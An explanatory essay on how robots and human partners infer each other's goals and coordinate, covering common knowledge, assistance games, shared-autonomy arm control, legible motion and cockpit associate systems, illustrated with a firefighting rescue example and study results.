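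With endless confirmations, the rescuer can be less sure of the same event. If the robot receives her message but its confirmation fails, she assigns a probability of only 0.47 to the message having arrived. The same problem affects a more demanding event, such as "at least ten messages have arrived". When exactly ten have arrived, the sender of the tenth has heard nothing back and assigns only 0.47 to its having arrived. No choice of event raises this probability above 0.47, so the partners never reach the 2/3 they need. For a joint action of this kind, a designer should therefore ask how sure the least certain partner can be, rather than how many confirmations the partners have exchanged.

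### How people manage without endless reasoning

Nobody works through an infinite series of beliefs before picking up one end of a sofa. Halpern and Moses offer another way to describe common knowledge that makes this less mysterious. The partners are in a state S in which everyone knows both the fact F and that they are in S:

S = E(F and S)

People can enter such a state in a single step when something happens openly in front of them. Halpern and Moses summarise two routes described by the psychologists Herbert Clark and Catherine Marshall. One is *shared presence*, as when the father gathers the children and speaks to them together. The other is membership of a community, which is how licensed drivers share an understanding of what a red light means. A handshake also works, because both people must take part at the same moment.

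Ordinary references also rely on shared presence. In an example from Fagin and colleagues, Ann asks Bob what he thought of "the movie" just after they have watched one together. Because they watched it side by side, she doesn't have to wonder whether he knows which film she means, or whether he knows that she knows.

Clark, drawing on Lewis, stated more exactly what an open event has to do. According to *An agent-based model of the formation and evolution of common ground* (Ye, Jung and colleagues, 2026), he held that a situation makes a fact common ground if everyone has information that the situation holds, the situation indicates to everyone that everyone has this information, and it also indicates the fact to everyone. People may then reason only a step or two up the chain, which is usually enough.

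Suppose an evacuation siren sounds while two firefighters stand together. Both hear it, each can tell that the other must hear it, and both have learned that it means "get out", so they can leave without speaking. If one of the two is a robot, any of these conditions may fail. The robot may have no microphone, or the firefighter may not know whether it has one or whether it can pick out a siren over the noise of the fire. The robot will not respond to the siren unless someone has programmed or trained it to. It may also be unable to detect whether the firefighter heard the siren through her mask.

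Standing next to a robot creates much less common ground than standing next to a colleague, because people have a fair idea of what a colleague can see and hear but less idea of what a robot can. A light that comes on whenever the robot detects an alarm would help, provided the person beside it knows what the light means and the robot has evidence that the person has seen it.

Community membership raises a similar issue. A robot can come with the crew's procedures installed, but the rescuer can't rely on them until she knows which ones it has. With a human recruit, she can infer most of this from the badge and uniform.

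Partners also need a convention for silence. According to Ye and colleagues, people talking face to face tend to take silence as rejection, while online they may take it either way. In their simulations of large groups, common ground collapsed when speakers took silence as acceptance and had many alternatives to choose from. The simulated groups were settling on things like slang, so the result is only suggestive for a team of two, but it fits the e-mail game, where the outcome depended on how each partner interpreted silence.

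### When a signal depends on how the partner will read it

Sometimes the risk in a joint action is less symmetrical than it is with the beam, and only the sender has to know something about the receiver. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies* (Sierra Miranda and Studer, 2025) illustrates this with Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players try to lay cards in order from 1 to 5. Each player sees everyone's cards except their own, and the rules allow few hints.

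Ann, Beth and Carl take turns in that order. Ann sees that Beth holds a 1 and Carl holds a 2. She could tell Beth about the 1, which Beth would then play, or she could tell Carl about his 2. If she tells Carl, Beth might wonder why Ann would point out a 2 that nobody can play yet, and conclude that she herself must be holding the 1. Beth then plays the 1 and Carl plays the 2, so one hint gets two cards played. Players call this move a *finesse*.

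Whether Ann should try it depends on who knows her strategy, which is to hint to Carl only when Beth has a 1.

| Who knows Ann's strategy | What happens if she hints to Carl |
|---|---|
| Only Ann | Beth learns nothing about her own card |
| Beth too, but Ann doesn't know that | Beth works out that she has a 1, but Ann couldn't have counted on it |
| Beth too, and Ann knows that | Beth works it out, and Ann can rely on her to do so |

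The hint works in the last two cases, but Ann can choose it safely only in the last. She needs just one more level of knowledge than Beth needs to read the hint, which is less than common knowledge. In practice, she can also choose it without being certain. If a failed finesse scored nothing, trying for two cards would be worth the risk whenever she was more than 50% sure that Beth would understand.

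The rescuer's silence at the smoky junction is a signal of the same sort. A robot that knows her habits can take it to mean "stretcher, as usual". But if she doesn't know that the robot will take it that way, she can't rely on silence and will stop to explain. This limits the value of a robot that quietly learns a person's habits from recordings, as GRAIL does. Its guesses may improve, but she may act as before because she has no evidence that it has learned. To save her the explanation, the robot has to show her that it understands, perhaps by setting off for the stretcher while she is still watching.

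Agreeing on a choice is more demanding when nobody announces it. Sierra Miranda and Studer consider two agents who must settle on either 0 or 1, when both know that these are the options. One of them picks the smaller number without saying so. Her choice is common knowledge if and only if her strategy is. In a rescue, a standing rule such as "search the nearest room first" could let both partners know where they are going without a message, as long as they also agree about which room is nearest.

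### Which tasks need more than a good guess

Halpern and Moses note that when partners have separate memories and communicate over a network, each level of knowledge makes some task possible that the level below does not. Four tasks from the fire show the differences that matter most in practice.

| Task | What is enough | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Setting a tool within the rescuer's reach | The robot's estimate of what she wants | She can see the tool, and take it or leave it |
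| Reading her silence as a request | The robot knows her habit, and she knows that it does | Otherwise she will stop to explain |
| Lifting the beam | Common belief strong enough for the stakes, here 2/3 | Lifting alone is worse than holding back |
| Lifting at exactly the same instant, with no risk of failure | Common knowledge | Doubt at any level removes the guarantee |

Most help resembles the case in the first row. The robot can infer that she needs a pry bar and put it down beside her without modeling what she thinks it knows. Handing her the bar requires slightly more, because the robot must not let go until she has hold of it. The robot can detect this by measuring her pull on the bar, and she can feel the resistance, so each gets a signal from the other.

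A useful test is whether her next action depends on what she expects the robot to do. If she would wait with the man anyway, fetching the stretcher needs only one-sided inference, since she can use it whenever it arrives. But if she might start dragging him out by herself, the robot needs to make sure she knows it is going, or it may come back to find the corridor blocked.

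## When should the machine help, ask or wait?

The robot may be fairly sure that the rescuer wants the stretcher and still do better not to fetch it yet, because a question might cost her less time than a wrong guess. Suppose that, in seconds of her time:

- correct help saves 10
- wrong help loses 20, because she has to send the robot back and clear the corridor
- a question costs 3 and settles what she wants
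- waiting saves nothing and costs nothing

If p is the probability of the goal that the robot thinks most likely, the expected savings are:

help = 10p − 20(1 − p) = 30p − 20

ask = 10 − 3 = 7

wait = 0

At the smoky junction, the robot estimated a 0.8 probability that she was going to the man. Fetching the stretcher would save 4 seconds on average, but asking first would save 7. The robot should therefore ask, even though one goal is four times as likely as the other. Helping without asking is better only when that probability is above 0.9.

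Now suppose she is on the radio to the incident commander, and a question would take 12 seconds of her time. Asking would lose 2 seconds overall, which is worse than waiting. The robot should then help whenever 30p − 20 is positive, that is, when p is above 2/3. At 0.8, it should fetch the stretcher without asking. If wrong help would lose her 60 seconds, p must be above about 0.86.

| Question costs | Wrong help loses | Help if p is above | Otherwise |
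|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 0.90 | Ask |
| 12 | 20 | 0.67 | Wait |
| 12 | 60 | 0.86 | Wait |
| 3 | 60 | 0.96 | Ask |

More generally, suppose correct help saves S, wrong help loses L, a question takes c, and the machine's guess about what the person wants is right with probability p. Asking is better than waiting when c is less than S. Helping is better than asking when p > 1 − c/(S + L), and better than waiting when p > L/(S + L). BALI, the kitchen system, leaves L out of its rule for when to ask.

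These thresholds assume that asking always reveals her goal. If fire noise makes the robot mishear one answer in ten, asking is worth only 4 seconds, and the robot should help without asking once p is above 0.8. The thresholds also assume that the robot can help with whichever goal she names. If it can only fetch the stretcher, asking is worth 10p − 3, so it should ask when p is between 0.3 and 0.85 and wait when p is lower.

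Waiting can also be worth more than zero, because the robot learns from what she does next. In the straight corridor with β = 0.5, her first step left raises the probability of the man to 0.73. If asking a question would take 12 seconds, the robot should help now under the 2/3 rule, for an expected saving of 1.9 seconds. But suppose it watches one more step, which loses one second whatever happens. There is a 61% chance that she steps left again, which raises the probability to 0.88 and the expected saving from helping to 6.4 seconds. If she steps right, the robot does nothing. Watching first saves about 2.9 seconds on average after subtracting the one-second delay, so the robot should wait another step even though the probability is already above the threshold.

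### A game in which only the person knows the goal

So far the rescuer has gone about her work while the robot decides what to do. But she can also make her goal easier to infer, as she does when she sweeps her torch across the bedroom door. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, put both partners' choices into one model, now usually called an *assistance game*. It has these parts:

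- the possible situations, the actions open to each partner, and the chance that each pair of actions leads from one situation to another
- a reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) for each situation s, human action a_H and robot action a_R, where θ stands for what the person wants
- a prior over the starting situation and θ, which both partners know
- a discount that makes later rewards count for less

Only the person learns θ at the start. She and the robot receive the same reward, so the robot gains only by pursuing what she wants. A solution is a pair of policies, one for each partner, that together earn the highest expected reward.

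In the best solution, the person may do something that looks slightly inefficient because it teaches the robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of someone who needs paperclips and staples. She first makes two items in any combination, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. She values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51, so if she were working alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. But the robot would conclude from this that she strongly prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, she loses 0.02 on her own turn, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50 in total.

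A robot that assumes people ignore it will miss lessons like this. In simulations with 500 randomly chosen sets of preferences, a robot learned more from a program that gave instructive demonstrations than from one that did the task as well as possible. The instructive program did best when the robot expected it to be moderately reliable. A robot with a very low β ignores what it sees, and one with a very high β expects the same behaviour for many preferences, so it can't tell them apart.

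When two partners each have private information, the time needed to find the best pair of policies can grow doubly exponentially with the size of the problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that an assistance game is easier to solve, because only one partner has private information, the value of θ. They replace the two partners with one imaginary coordinator, who doesn't know θ and gives each partner a rule to follow. This turns the game into a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), a standard model of acting step by step without seeing everything that matters. The robot then only has to track the current situation and its posterior for θ.

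Even so, the coordinator's rule for the person must specify her move for every goal she might have. With ten possible goals and four possible moves, there are about a million (4¹⁰) such rules at each step. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports that solving these games had been intractable until then, and uses the fact that the person has full information to derive a more efficient exact method. No method can list every goal in a game like the one in *AssistanceZero* (2025), where a program helps to build Minecraft structures and there are around 10⁴⁰⁰ possible designs.

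The model also makes strong assumptions about the person. It assumes that she knows exactly what she wants, that this never changes, and that she and the robot can both see the whole situation and each other's actions. The rescuer could still turn from the man to the cabinet after a radio message, if θ describes something lasting, such as how she weighs lives against property. But the model cannot represent a rescuer who is mistaken about the situation, for example because she read the floor plan upside down.

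The best solution also assumes that the partners can agree on their policies before she learns her goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can program a person to follow her half of a computed pair of policies, and they leave open how two independent partners would reach matching ones. This matters because several pairs may be equally good. A sweep of the torch could mean "he is in here" or "I have checked in here", and either code works if both partners use it. If they use different codes, the robot brings the stretcher to the wrong room. The model therefore assumes much of the common ground that a real team has to build.

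### Helping before the goal is clear

One way to make the problem manageable is to ignore the person's teaching and consider only what the robot should do while it is unsure. Sometimes one action helps with several goals. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the rescuer wants the man and a 40% chance that she wants the fuse box, and she is too busy for questions. With the first set of time penalties, fetching the stretcher would lose 2 seconds on average. But clearing rubble from a stretch of corridor she must cross might save her 4 seconds whichever she wants. The robot should clear the rubble, even though it could do something more useful if it knew her goal.

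Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, apply this idea to robot arms that people steer with a joystick. Their method chooses the robot action a with the lowest

Σ p(g) × Q_g(a)

where p(g) is the posterior for goal g, and Q_g(a) is the cost of taking action a now and then finishing the task in the best way for that goal. If three objects lie ahead, moving forward lowers the cost for all of them, so the arm moves forward before it knows which one the user wants. If the hand is exactly between two objects, no movement helps with both, and the arm leaves the choice to the user.

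Each Q_g is the cost of finishing when the goal is known, so the formula in effect assumes that the goal will be certain after the next step. This assumption makes the formula fast enough to run 50 times a second, but it also gives the robot no reason ever to ask. In the stretcher example, the formula would value a one-second wait at 9 seconds, because it assumes her goal will be known by then, and the robot would never spend 3 seconds on a question worth only 7. Javdani and colleagues argue that the assumption is acceptable when someone is steering the arm, because every push of the joystick gives the robot new evidence. The assumption suits the rescuer less well, since she may do nothing informative for some time.

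They compared their method with *blending*. In blending, the robot picks the most likely goal and, as it grows more confident, adds its own movement towards that goal to the user's commands. Ten people with experience in robotics used both methods to grasp a canteen, a block and a cup. With the new method, participants were faster and moved the joystick less, but they felt less in control. On a scale from 1 (prefer blending) to 7 (prefer the new method), their average rating was 2.9, although with ten people this was not statistically significant. One participant disliked the feeling that the arm had "a mind of its own", and another complained of "unplanned motion".

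The recorded movements suggest one reason for the split in opinion. Some of those who liked the new method let the arm do most of the moving and nudged it towards the right object. Those who preferred blending often pushed against the arm, which was taking a different route from theirs. The formula assumes that people steer as if the robot gave no help, but neither group quite did so. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (2015), the first report of this experiment, recommends learning how each user prefers the robot to help.

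The result was different in a harder task, for which Javdani and colleagues recruited 23 able-bodied people to position a fork above one of three bites of food. They analysed the results of 22. The joystick could control only two of the robot arm's six directions of movement at a time, so people had to keep switching modes. Each person tried four methods: steering alone, blending, the new method, and full automation in which the robot chose the bite.

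Blending helped very little. For 69% of the time, the robot was not confident enough to assist, and on average it took 29.4 seconds to reach the required confidence. By then the user had already done the hardest part, turning the fork to point downwards. That step is the same for every bite, so the new method could help with it from the start. People using it succeeded more often and finished faster than with blending or steering without help, and eight of the 22 never had to switch modes. They also ranked it above blending, although they still felt less in control.

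Full automation was the fastest, but people tended to prefer steering the arm themselves (the difference in preference was not statistically significant). Many complained that full automation didn't let them choose their food. The new method also interfered with users' control when the camera misjudged where a bite was, because the arm kept moving the fork back to the wrong spot while they tried to correct it.

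In a third experiment, 28 people tied bows around four boxes while a robot stamped them. The robot had to help by staying out of the way, so it worked towards boxes that the person was unlikely to want next. With the new method, people spent less time idle or too close to the robot's hand than they did with a robot that guessed the person's box once it was 50% confident and then stopped watching. The results for total time were mixed, partly because the comparison robot could use a better planner for its arm movements once it had committed to a box.

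### Reading a request as part of a joint plan

People often tell a partner only part of what they want. Someone who asks for "the red key" when there are three red keys expects the listener to work out which one they mean. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) presents a program called CLIPS that does this by inferring what plan for both partners would have led to the request.

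Their puzzle adds a robot partner to the gem maze from the SIPS tests. A human player wants one of four coloured gems, each key opens one door of its own colour, and the robot can fetch keys and unlock doors. CLIPS assumes that the player behaves as follows:

1. She has a goal, which is one of the gems.
2. She makes a noisily rational joint plan, which covers her own actions and the robot's.
3. She carries out her part and expects the robot to do the rest.
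4. If she speaks, she mentions only a few important steps of the plan, such as handing over a key.

CLIPS then works backwards by inverse planning, but uses her words as evidence as well as her movements. For each possible plan, a language model estimates how likely she would be to say those words, by scoring how well they express the planned steps. In the red-key example, the player's movements and request together fit a plan to reach the yellow gem in which the robot hands her key 2, so CLIPS picks up that key. A program that takes the request literally might bring key 1 or key 4, since they are also red.

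The request is also evidence about the goal. Suppose her movements fit the yellow and green gems equally well, but only the plan for the yellow gem needs a red key. If she would ask for a red key 30% of the time when she wants the yellow gem and 1% of the time when she wants the green one, her request raises the probability of the yellow gem from 0.5 to 0.97. Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues studied a similar puzzle in *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions*. They found that as soon as the player asked the robot to unlock a door, both people and their model could rule out a gem she was able to reach alone.

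CLIPS can fill in an incomplete request because it works from the whole plan. When the player asks for one red key but her route has two red doors, CLIPS fetches two. It chooses its actions by averaging the cost over the possible goals, much as Javdani and colleagues do. When she asks it to open a red door and there are two, it opens the one that leads to both gems she might want.

CLIPS must not treat its own behaviour as evidence of what the person it is helping wants. If it counted its own inaction so far as part of her plan, it would infer that she had chosen a goal for which she needed no help. Javdani and colleagues take the same precaution with the robot arm, which would otherwise move towards an object and then treat that movement as evidence that the user wanted the object.

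Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested CLIPS on 30 of these puzzles and compared it with several other methods. They also asked 100 people to judge the player's goal and choose how the robot should help. In the table, precision is the share of the chosen help that was right, and recall is the share of the right help that was chosen. Length is the number of steps needed to finish, with CLIPS set at 1.

| Method | Probability given to the true goal | Precision | Recall | Length |
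|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| People | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.85 | – |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 1.26 |
| Movements only | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 1.68 |
| Literal, easiest match | – | 0.65 | 0.54 | 1.55 |
| Literal, random match | – | 0.58 | 0.47 | 1.54 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.37 | – |

CLIPS nearly always chose the right help, although it gave the true goal a probability of only 0.74, partly because some puzzles left the goal ambiguous. Following the request literally made the task about 55% longer. CLIPS was also tested on 25 simulated household tasks. For example, if the person had put three plates on the table and asked for "the forks and knives", the robot had to work out that she wanted three of each. On these tasks, CLIPS gave the true goal a probability of 0.63, and following instructions literally took 48% longer.

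The low score for GPT-4V, an early language model that could process images, is weak evidence about newer models. It received only the last frame of each puzzle and no worked examples. The tests also suited CLIPS, because Zhi-Xuan and colleagues designed the puzzles to make requests ambiguous, and the simulated person receiving help followed a joint plan of the kind CLIPS assumes. CLIPS stopped updating its estimate once it began to help, and it has to check every goal on its list. It also can't ask questions, so it would guess about the red key even when asking would take three seconds and a wrong guess would waste a minute.

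### Making the robot's own goal clear

The rescuer also has to infer the robot's goal, since she needs to know whether the stretcher is on its way. *Legible* motion lets an observer work out the robot's goal quickly and confidently. *Predictable* motion is what an observer who already knew the goal would expect. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014) point out in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* that these involve inferences in opposite directions, from movement to goal for legible motion and from goal to movement for predictable motion.

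The most predictable path can differ from the one that makes the robot's goal clearest. Suppose the stretcher and the main switch are two metres apart along the far wall of an entrance hall, and the robot starts four metres from the wall, midway between them. The most predictable path to the stretcher is a straight line, but for the first metre or so that line stays close to the path to the switch. If the robot bears towards the stretcher's side early on, it travels further but makes its goal clearer. The table shows the probability a rescuer would assign to the stretcher being the goal when the robot is halfway to the wall, assuming an even prior and the noisily rational model with β = 2 per metre.

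| Robot's path | Total distance | Probability of the stretcher at halfway |
|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4.12 m | 0.71 |
| Slight bend | 4.24 m | 0.84 |
| Wide bend | 4.56 m | 0.91 |

The slight bend adds 12 centimetres and the wide one 44, so most of the gain in clarity comes cheaply. A common measure of legibility, which *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) sets out, averages the probability of the true goal over the whole movement and gives more weight to the early part:

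legibility = Σ f(t) × P(true goal | path up to t) / Σ f(t)

Here f(t) is the weight at time t. Early clarity gets more weight because the rescuer can use it to decide what to do next.

In the model, a wider bend is always better because it makes the switch look less likely, but real observers stop following at some point. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, limited how far the path could depart from the expected one and tested the results on novices. Exaggeration made the goal significantly clearer up to a certain limit, but beyond it people became confused and less confident about what the robot was doing. A likely reason is that the model's observer considers only two goals, whereas a rescuer who sees the robot swing three metres to one side may wonder whether it is going somewhere else entirely.

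There is some evidence that clearer robot motion helps a team. *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) reports that predictable and legible motion improved performance in a physical task that people shared with a robot, made the collaboration feel more fluent to them, and increased their trust in the robot. *Differences of Human Perceptions of a Robot Moving* (2020) cites a study in which legible motion led to more fluid collaboration than predictable motion did.

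A robot should make clear what the other person needs to know to decide what to do. In *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis, 2026), 45 people walked up and down a hallway, putting stickers on a board at each end, while a robot came the other way. Someone walking towards a robot in a hallway can already tell where it is going, but needs to know which side it will pass on. People moved more smoothly when the robot signalled which side it would pass on than when it signalled its destination, and they rated it as more competent and less tiring to deal with. The benefit was clearest when the robot could revise its choice of side as the person moved.

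In a second experiment with 45 people, legible motion still helped distracted people walk smoothly, although their ratings of the robot did not consistently reflect this benefit. Goyal and colleagues represent distraction as a lower β in the observer's inference, so a fully distracted person learns nothing from the robot's path. By that model, a robot would need to bend its path more widely or use some other signal to make its intent clear to a preoccupied rescuer.

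*Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) notes that jitter or a sudden change of route can surprise even someone who knows where the robot is going. This matters for a robot that keeps revising its estimate of a person's goal. If it turns back towards the switch each time it becomes less confident in that estimate, the rescuer will learn little from its path, even if each movement is legible.

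### A confident inference is not permission

In the grasping experiment, the robot arm often did roughly what people wanted, but they still felt that they were not in control. Their ratings of the two methods differed more on whether they felt in control than on whether the robot did what they wanted. A posterior is an estimate of what someone wants, not of whether she wants the robot to do it or whether the decision is hers.

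Suppose the robot is 99% sure that the rescuer wants the power off. The main switch also controls the lights on the floor where a second crew is working, and only the incident commander may order a shutdown. More evidence about what the rescuer wants would not authorise the robot to cut the power. If the robot also weighed the risk to the second crew, it would be more cautious, but it might still calculate that cutting the power was worth that risk. It therefore needs a rule that prevents it from cutting the power until the incident commander agrees.

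This gives the robot a reason to ask that the earlier calculation leaves out. With the first set of times, a robot that is 99% sure of the answer saves an average of only 0.3 seconds by asking, less than the 3 seconds the question takes, because the answer saves 30 seconds just one time in a hundred. The robot should still ask the commander, because it needs a "yes" before it can act, however well it can predict the answer.

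Asking every time would make the robot nearly as slow as one that waits for orders, so a crew would do better to settle most permissions in advance. The crew might let the robot fetch equipment without asking, since people can ignore a stretcher they don't need, but require a spoken order for anything hard to undo. Some cockpit assistants set similar limits by intervening in stages. Permission should also end when the person resists. If a robotic arm is dragging a fork back while the user is trying to move it, the arm should stop, whatever its estimate of the user's goal.

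For actions between these extremes, the robot can begin in a way that makes its goal clear and is easy to stop. If it is going to close a door, it can move slowly along a path that makes the door its obvious target, which gives the rescuer a few seconds to call it back. Her silence counts as consent only if they have agreed that it does and she has seen the robot move.

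## What have assistants built for aircrews shown?

Since the 1980s, designers of cockpit software have been deciding when a machine should help, ask or wait. An *associate system* tracks what a crew is doing and adapts the displays or takes over tasks accordingly. The US Air Force's Pilot's Associate, meant for fighters, was one of the first. Professional pilots have flown realistic simulated missions with later systems.

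Military pilots have a strong reason to want a computer that infers their intent, because a pilot with a missile on the way can't stop to explain what they need. McCoy and Boys describe one design for the Pilot's Associate in *A Performance Modelling Approach to Intelligent Decision Support Systems*, and name limited time and high workload as the main reasons for inferring intent.

Flying also makes intent easier to infer. Miller explains in *User Acceptance of an Intelligent User Interface* (1999) that the US Army works out its helicopter procedures exhaustively and trains pilots extensively in them, so most situations have a known response. Crews also act mainly through switches, sticks and screens, which give the computer an exact record of what they do, whereas the robot in the smoky building has only a camera.

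### Early systems

McCoy and Boys proposed inferring a pilot's intent by reversing the steps of a program that designers already used to predict what a pilot will do. The program works out what a situation demands, picks a procedure and predicts the next action. Reversed, the steps go from the action to the procedure and then to its purpose. This is inverse planning with a book of procedures in place of a planner. For example, if a pilot opens the systems menu just after an engine has shown signs of trouble, the computer can infer that the pilot wants the detailed engine page.

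An unexpected action is harder to interpret. The computer may have inferred the wrong purpose, in which case it should revise its estimate. If the pilot has skipped a step, the computer should supply it, and if the pilot has not seen something important, the computer should show it. McCoy and Boys report no trials, so it is unclear how well a program could tell these cases apart.

Lockheed's version of the Pilot's Associate used a program called OPAL. As Callantine, Mitchell and Palmer (1999), in *GT-CATS*, describe it, OPAL looks for an explanation of each action in a fixed order:

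1. Does the action fit a procedure that is already under way?
2. If not, does it support a plan that the pilot is already following?
3. If not, could it support some other plan or goal that makes sense in the current situation?
4. If not, it may be an error.

Because of this order, OPAL favours the explanation that the pilot is carrying on as before and will miss a mistake that fits some sensible plan.

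Cooper, Horvitz and Curry (1988), in *Conceptual Design of Goal Understanding Systems*, used probabilities instead. Their prototype, built for NASA, tracked three competing goals. It set each goal's probability partly from the phase of flight, and could then revise it based on the pilot's actions, radar findings or talk with air traffic control. Jain and Argall's filter for robot arms used a similar idea 30 years later. Cooper and colleagues show two runs that differ only in two extra observations, which shift the probabilities. These runs illustrate the method but don't show how often it would be right about a real pilot.

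### Testing OFMspert

The best early evidence comes from outside the cockpit. OFMspert (Operator Function Model Expert System) followed people as they ran a simulated NASA satellite control room. This work was much calmer than air combat, so developers at Georgia Tech could build and test OFMspert in stages.

*Human-Computer Interaction in Distributed Supervisory Control Tasks* (Mitchell, 1989) describes OFMspert, a program that keeps a running list of the operator's likely goals, plans and tasks. When something happens in the control room, the program adds the tasks the event requires. When the operator acts, it links the action to every listed task the action could serve.

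Suppose a component called RUP2 fails. OFMspert adds a plan to replace it, which includes finding a spare that nobody has booked. If the operator then opens the schedule for RUP1, a component of the same type, the program infers that they are looking for a spare. If they open the schedule for NAS5, a different type of component, the program can't explain the action.

OFMspert links each action to every task it could serve, so it can credit an operator with checks that never happened. If a page shows data for two satellites, OFMspert counts both as checked, even if the operator looked at only one.

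Mitchell reports two validation studies. The first compared an expert's interpretations of recorded actions with OFMspert's. In the second, operators said aloud what each action was for as they worked. The table shows how often OFMspert's interpretations matched the expert's and the operators' for 8 of the 13 types of action.

| Operator's action | Agreed with the expert | Agreed with the operators |
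|---|---|---|
| Set up equipment for a satellite | 100% | 100% |
| Release equipment | 97% | 100% |
| Replace faulty equipment | 75% | 95% |
| Fix a scheduling failure | 91% | 61% |
| Open the main data page | 96% | 70% |
| Open an equipment schedule | 22% | 90% |
| Open the events page | 18% | 54% |
| Open the page of pending items | 17% | 33% |

OFMspert was best at explaining commands that changed something, most of which serve one obvious task. It was worst at explaining why people opened certain pages, since someone may open a page for any of several reasons or just to look around.

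For equipment schedules, OFMspert's inferences matched the operators' own accounts 90% of the time but the expert's judgments only 22%. The two studies used different sessions, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the expert often misjudged why operators opened those pages. An expert's opinion may therefore be a poor standard for judging intent inference. The operators' accounts can also be wrong, because people can invent a reason when asked for one.

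The developers then gave OFMspert the ability to carry out commands and called the result Ally. They compared one operator working with Ally to two people working together. *ALLY* reports that operators did at least as well with the program as with a human associate, and sometimes better. Callantine and colleagues summarise the evaluation as finding no significant differences in performance. Both accounts are encouraging, but they concern the whole assistant, so they don't show how much of its value came from inferring intent.

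OFMspert did less well when its developers applied it to flying a Boeing 727. According to Callantine and colleagues, its model of separate states and events poorly represented the continuous work of navigating in an older cockpit. They applied their own system, GT-CATS, to the Boeing 757 and 767, where pilots can navigate by choosing autopilot modes. In a test with airline pilots, they found it effective at predicting and interpreting the pilots' actions in real time. They limit the method to systems where the computer has data on the state of the machine, the operator's goals and the standard procedures.

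### How a helicopter could infer an unseen enemy

The US Army's Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate was a much larger project, with a five-year, $80 million contract. It was designed for a future attack and scout helicopter with a crew of two. Miller describes the part that inferred intent and managed the displays.

Its task model, a *task network*, covered essentially everything a crew could do in the aircraft, including alternative ways of doing each task. The network was tailored to the mission before take-off. Each task had conditions that marked its start and end, such as a pilot's action or a change in the outside world. The software used these to track which tasks were finished, under way or due next.

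A separate program compared the crew's behaviour with this network to check whether the crew was still following the plan. If the crew meets an unexpected enemy while flying towards an area it has to scout, it should switch to a task called "actions on contact", in which it evades, scans the area and reports what it has found. If a sensor detects the enemy, the software starts this task automatically.

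But the sensors could be wrong, and they couldn't detect small-arms fire at all, so the software also tracked what the crew did. If the pilots began flying evasively, swinging their weapons round and talking on the radio, it could match this behaviour to a stored template and infer that they had met an enemy.

Some invented numbers show why a pattern works better than a single sign. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the crew has just come under fire, and that each sign has the following probability:

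| Sign | If under fire | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Evasive turn | 60% | 5% |
| Weapons swing round | 50% | 5% |
| Radio call | 70% | 20% |

The turn alone raises the probability of enemy fire to 39%. All three signs raise it to 96%, if they are independent given what is happening. (The actual system matched templates and didn't necessarily calculate probabilities like these.)

A crew making a planned attack may also turn hard, aim and use the radio. With the same numbers, if a planned attack also has a 5% prior and produces these signs equally often, the probability that the crew has come under fire is only 49% after all three signs. The real system had trouble with this distinction, and after the trials Miller listed telling a deliberate attack from actions on contact among the things to improve.

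A wrong inference mattered because the software rearranged the cockpit displays to suit the task. It moved pop-up windows away from important information. During actions on contact, it could also remove route markings from the map, add threat symbols and zoom in on the area around the threats. A pilot who was only flying past a threat might lose the route markings while still needing them.

The crew therefore needed to see what the software had inferred. Each pilot had four small buttons at the upper right of the main instrument panel, with text on them showing:

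- the current part of the mission
- the pilot's most important task
- the copilot's most important task
- the software's own most important task

A pilot could press a button to replace the inferred task with the right one. According to Miller, earlier associate systems had no such direct way to see and correct the inference.

The display is a simple form of grounding, but a pilot who doesn't press anything may either agree with it or be too busy to look at it.

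### What eight pilots thought

In February and March 1998, eight pilots in four crews of two tested the system in Boeing's full-mission simulator in Mesa, Arizona. Each pilot first received about 11 hours of simulator training and 14 hours in the classroom.

Each crew flew 14 short scenarios and four full missions of 60 to 90 minutes. They had the associate for half of the scenarios and half of the missions. For the rest, they had the same advanced sensors, communications and targeting systems but no associate. The order of the full missions varied between crews to reduce the effect of practice.

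The trials tested only part of the design. The software inferred just one task, actions on contact, and it didn't decide which jobs to give to the pilots and which to automate. The pilots' ratings of the inference, on scales from 1 to 5, were fairly good:

- It recognised actions on contact when it should have "frequently" (4.15).
- It wrongly switched to that task somewhere between "seldom" and "now and then" (2.40).
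- The four buttons were "of considerable use" (4.0 to 4.4, depending on the button).

The pilots also rated how useful the display changes were, and three of the four kinds met the pass mark, an average of 3.5, that the team had set before the trials. Pilots found the system almost always predictable. They could turn off any of the display changes, but all eight left everything on in the full missions.

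Pilots reported a statistically significant drop in workload with the associate, with an average score of 46 compared with 57 without it. They also rated themselves, on average, more than half a point more effective on the five-point scale across four kinds of mission task. But their answers to the workload questionnaire's question about performance did not differ significantly.

These ratings matter because a crew that dislikes an assistant will switch it off, but they are weak evidence about whether the assistant inferred intent correctly. Suppose a crew comes under fire four times in a mission and flies past 20 other threats that it means to ignore. If the software recognises 90% of the attacks and wrongly reacts to 10% of the threats it should ignore, it will rearrange the displays 5.6 times on average, and two of those times will be mistakes. A pilot could fairly say that it "seldom"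 reacted wrongly, since it ignored 18 of the 20 threats, even though more than a third of its reactions would be wrong.

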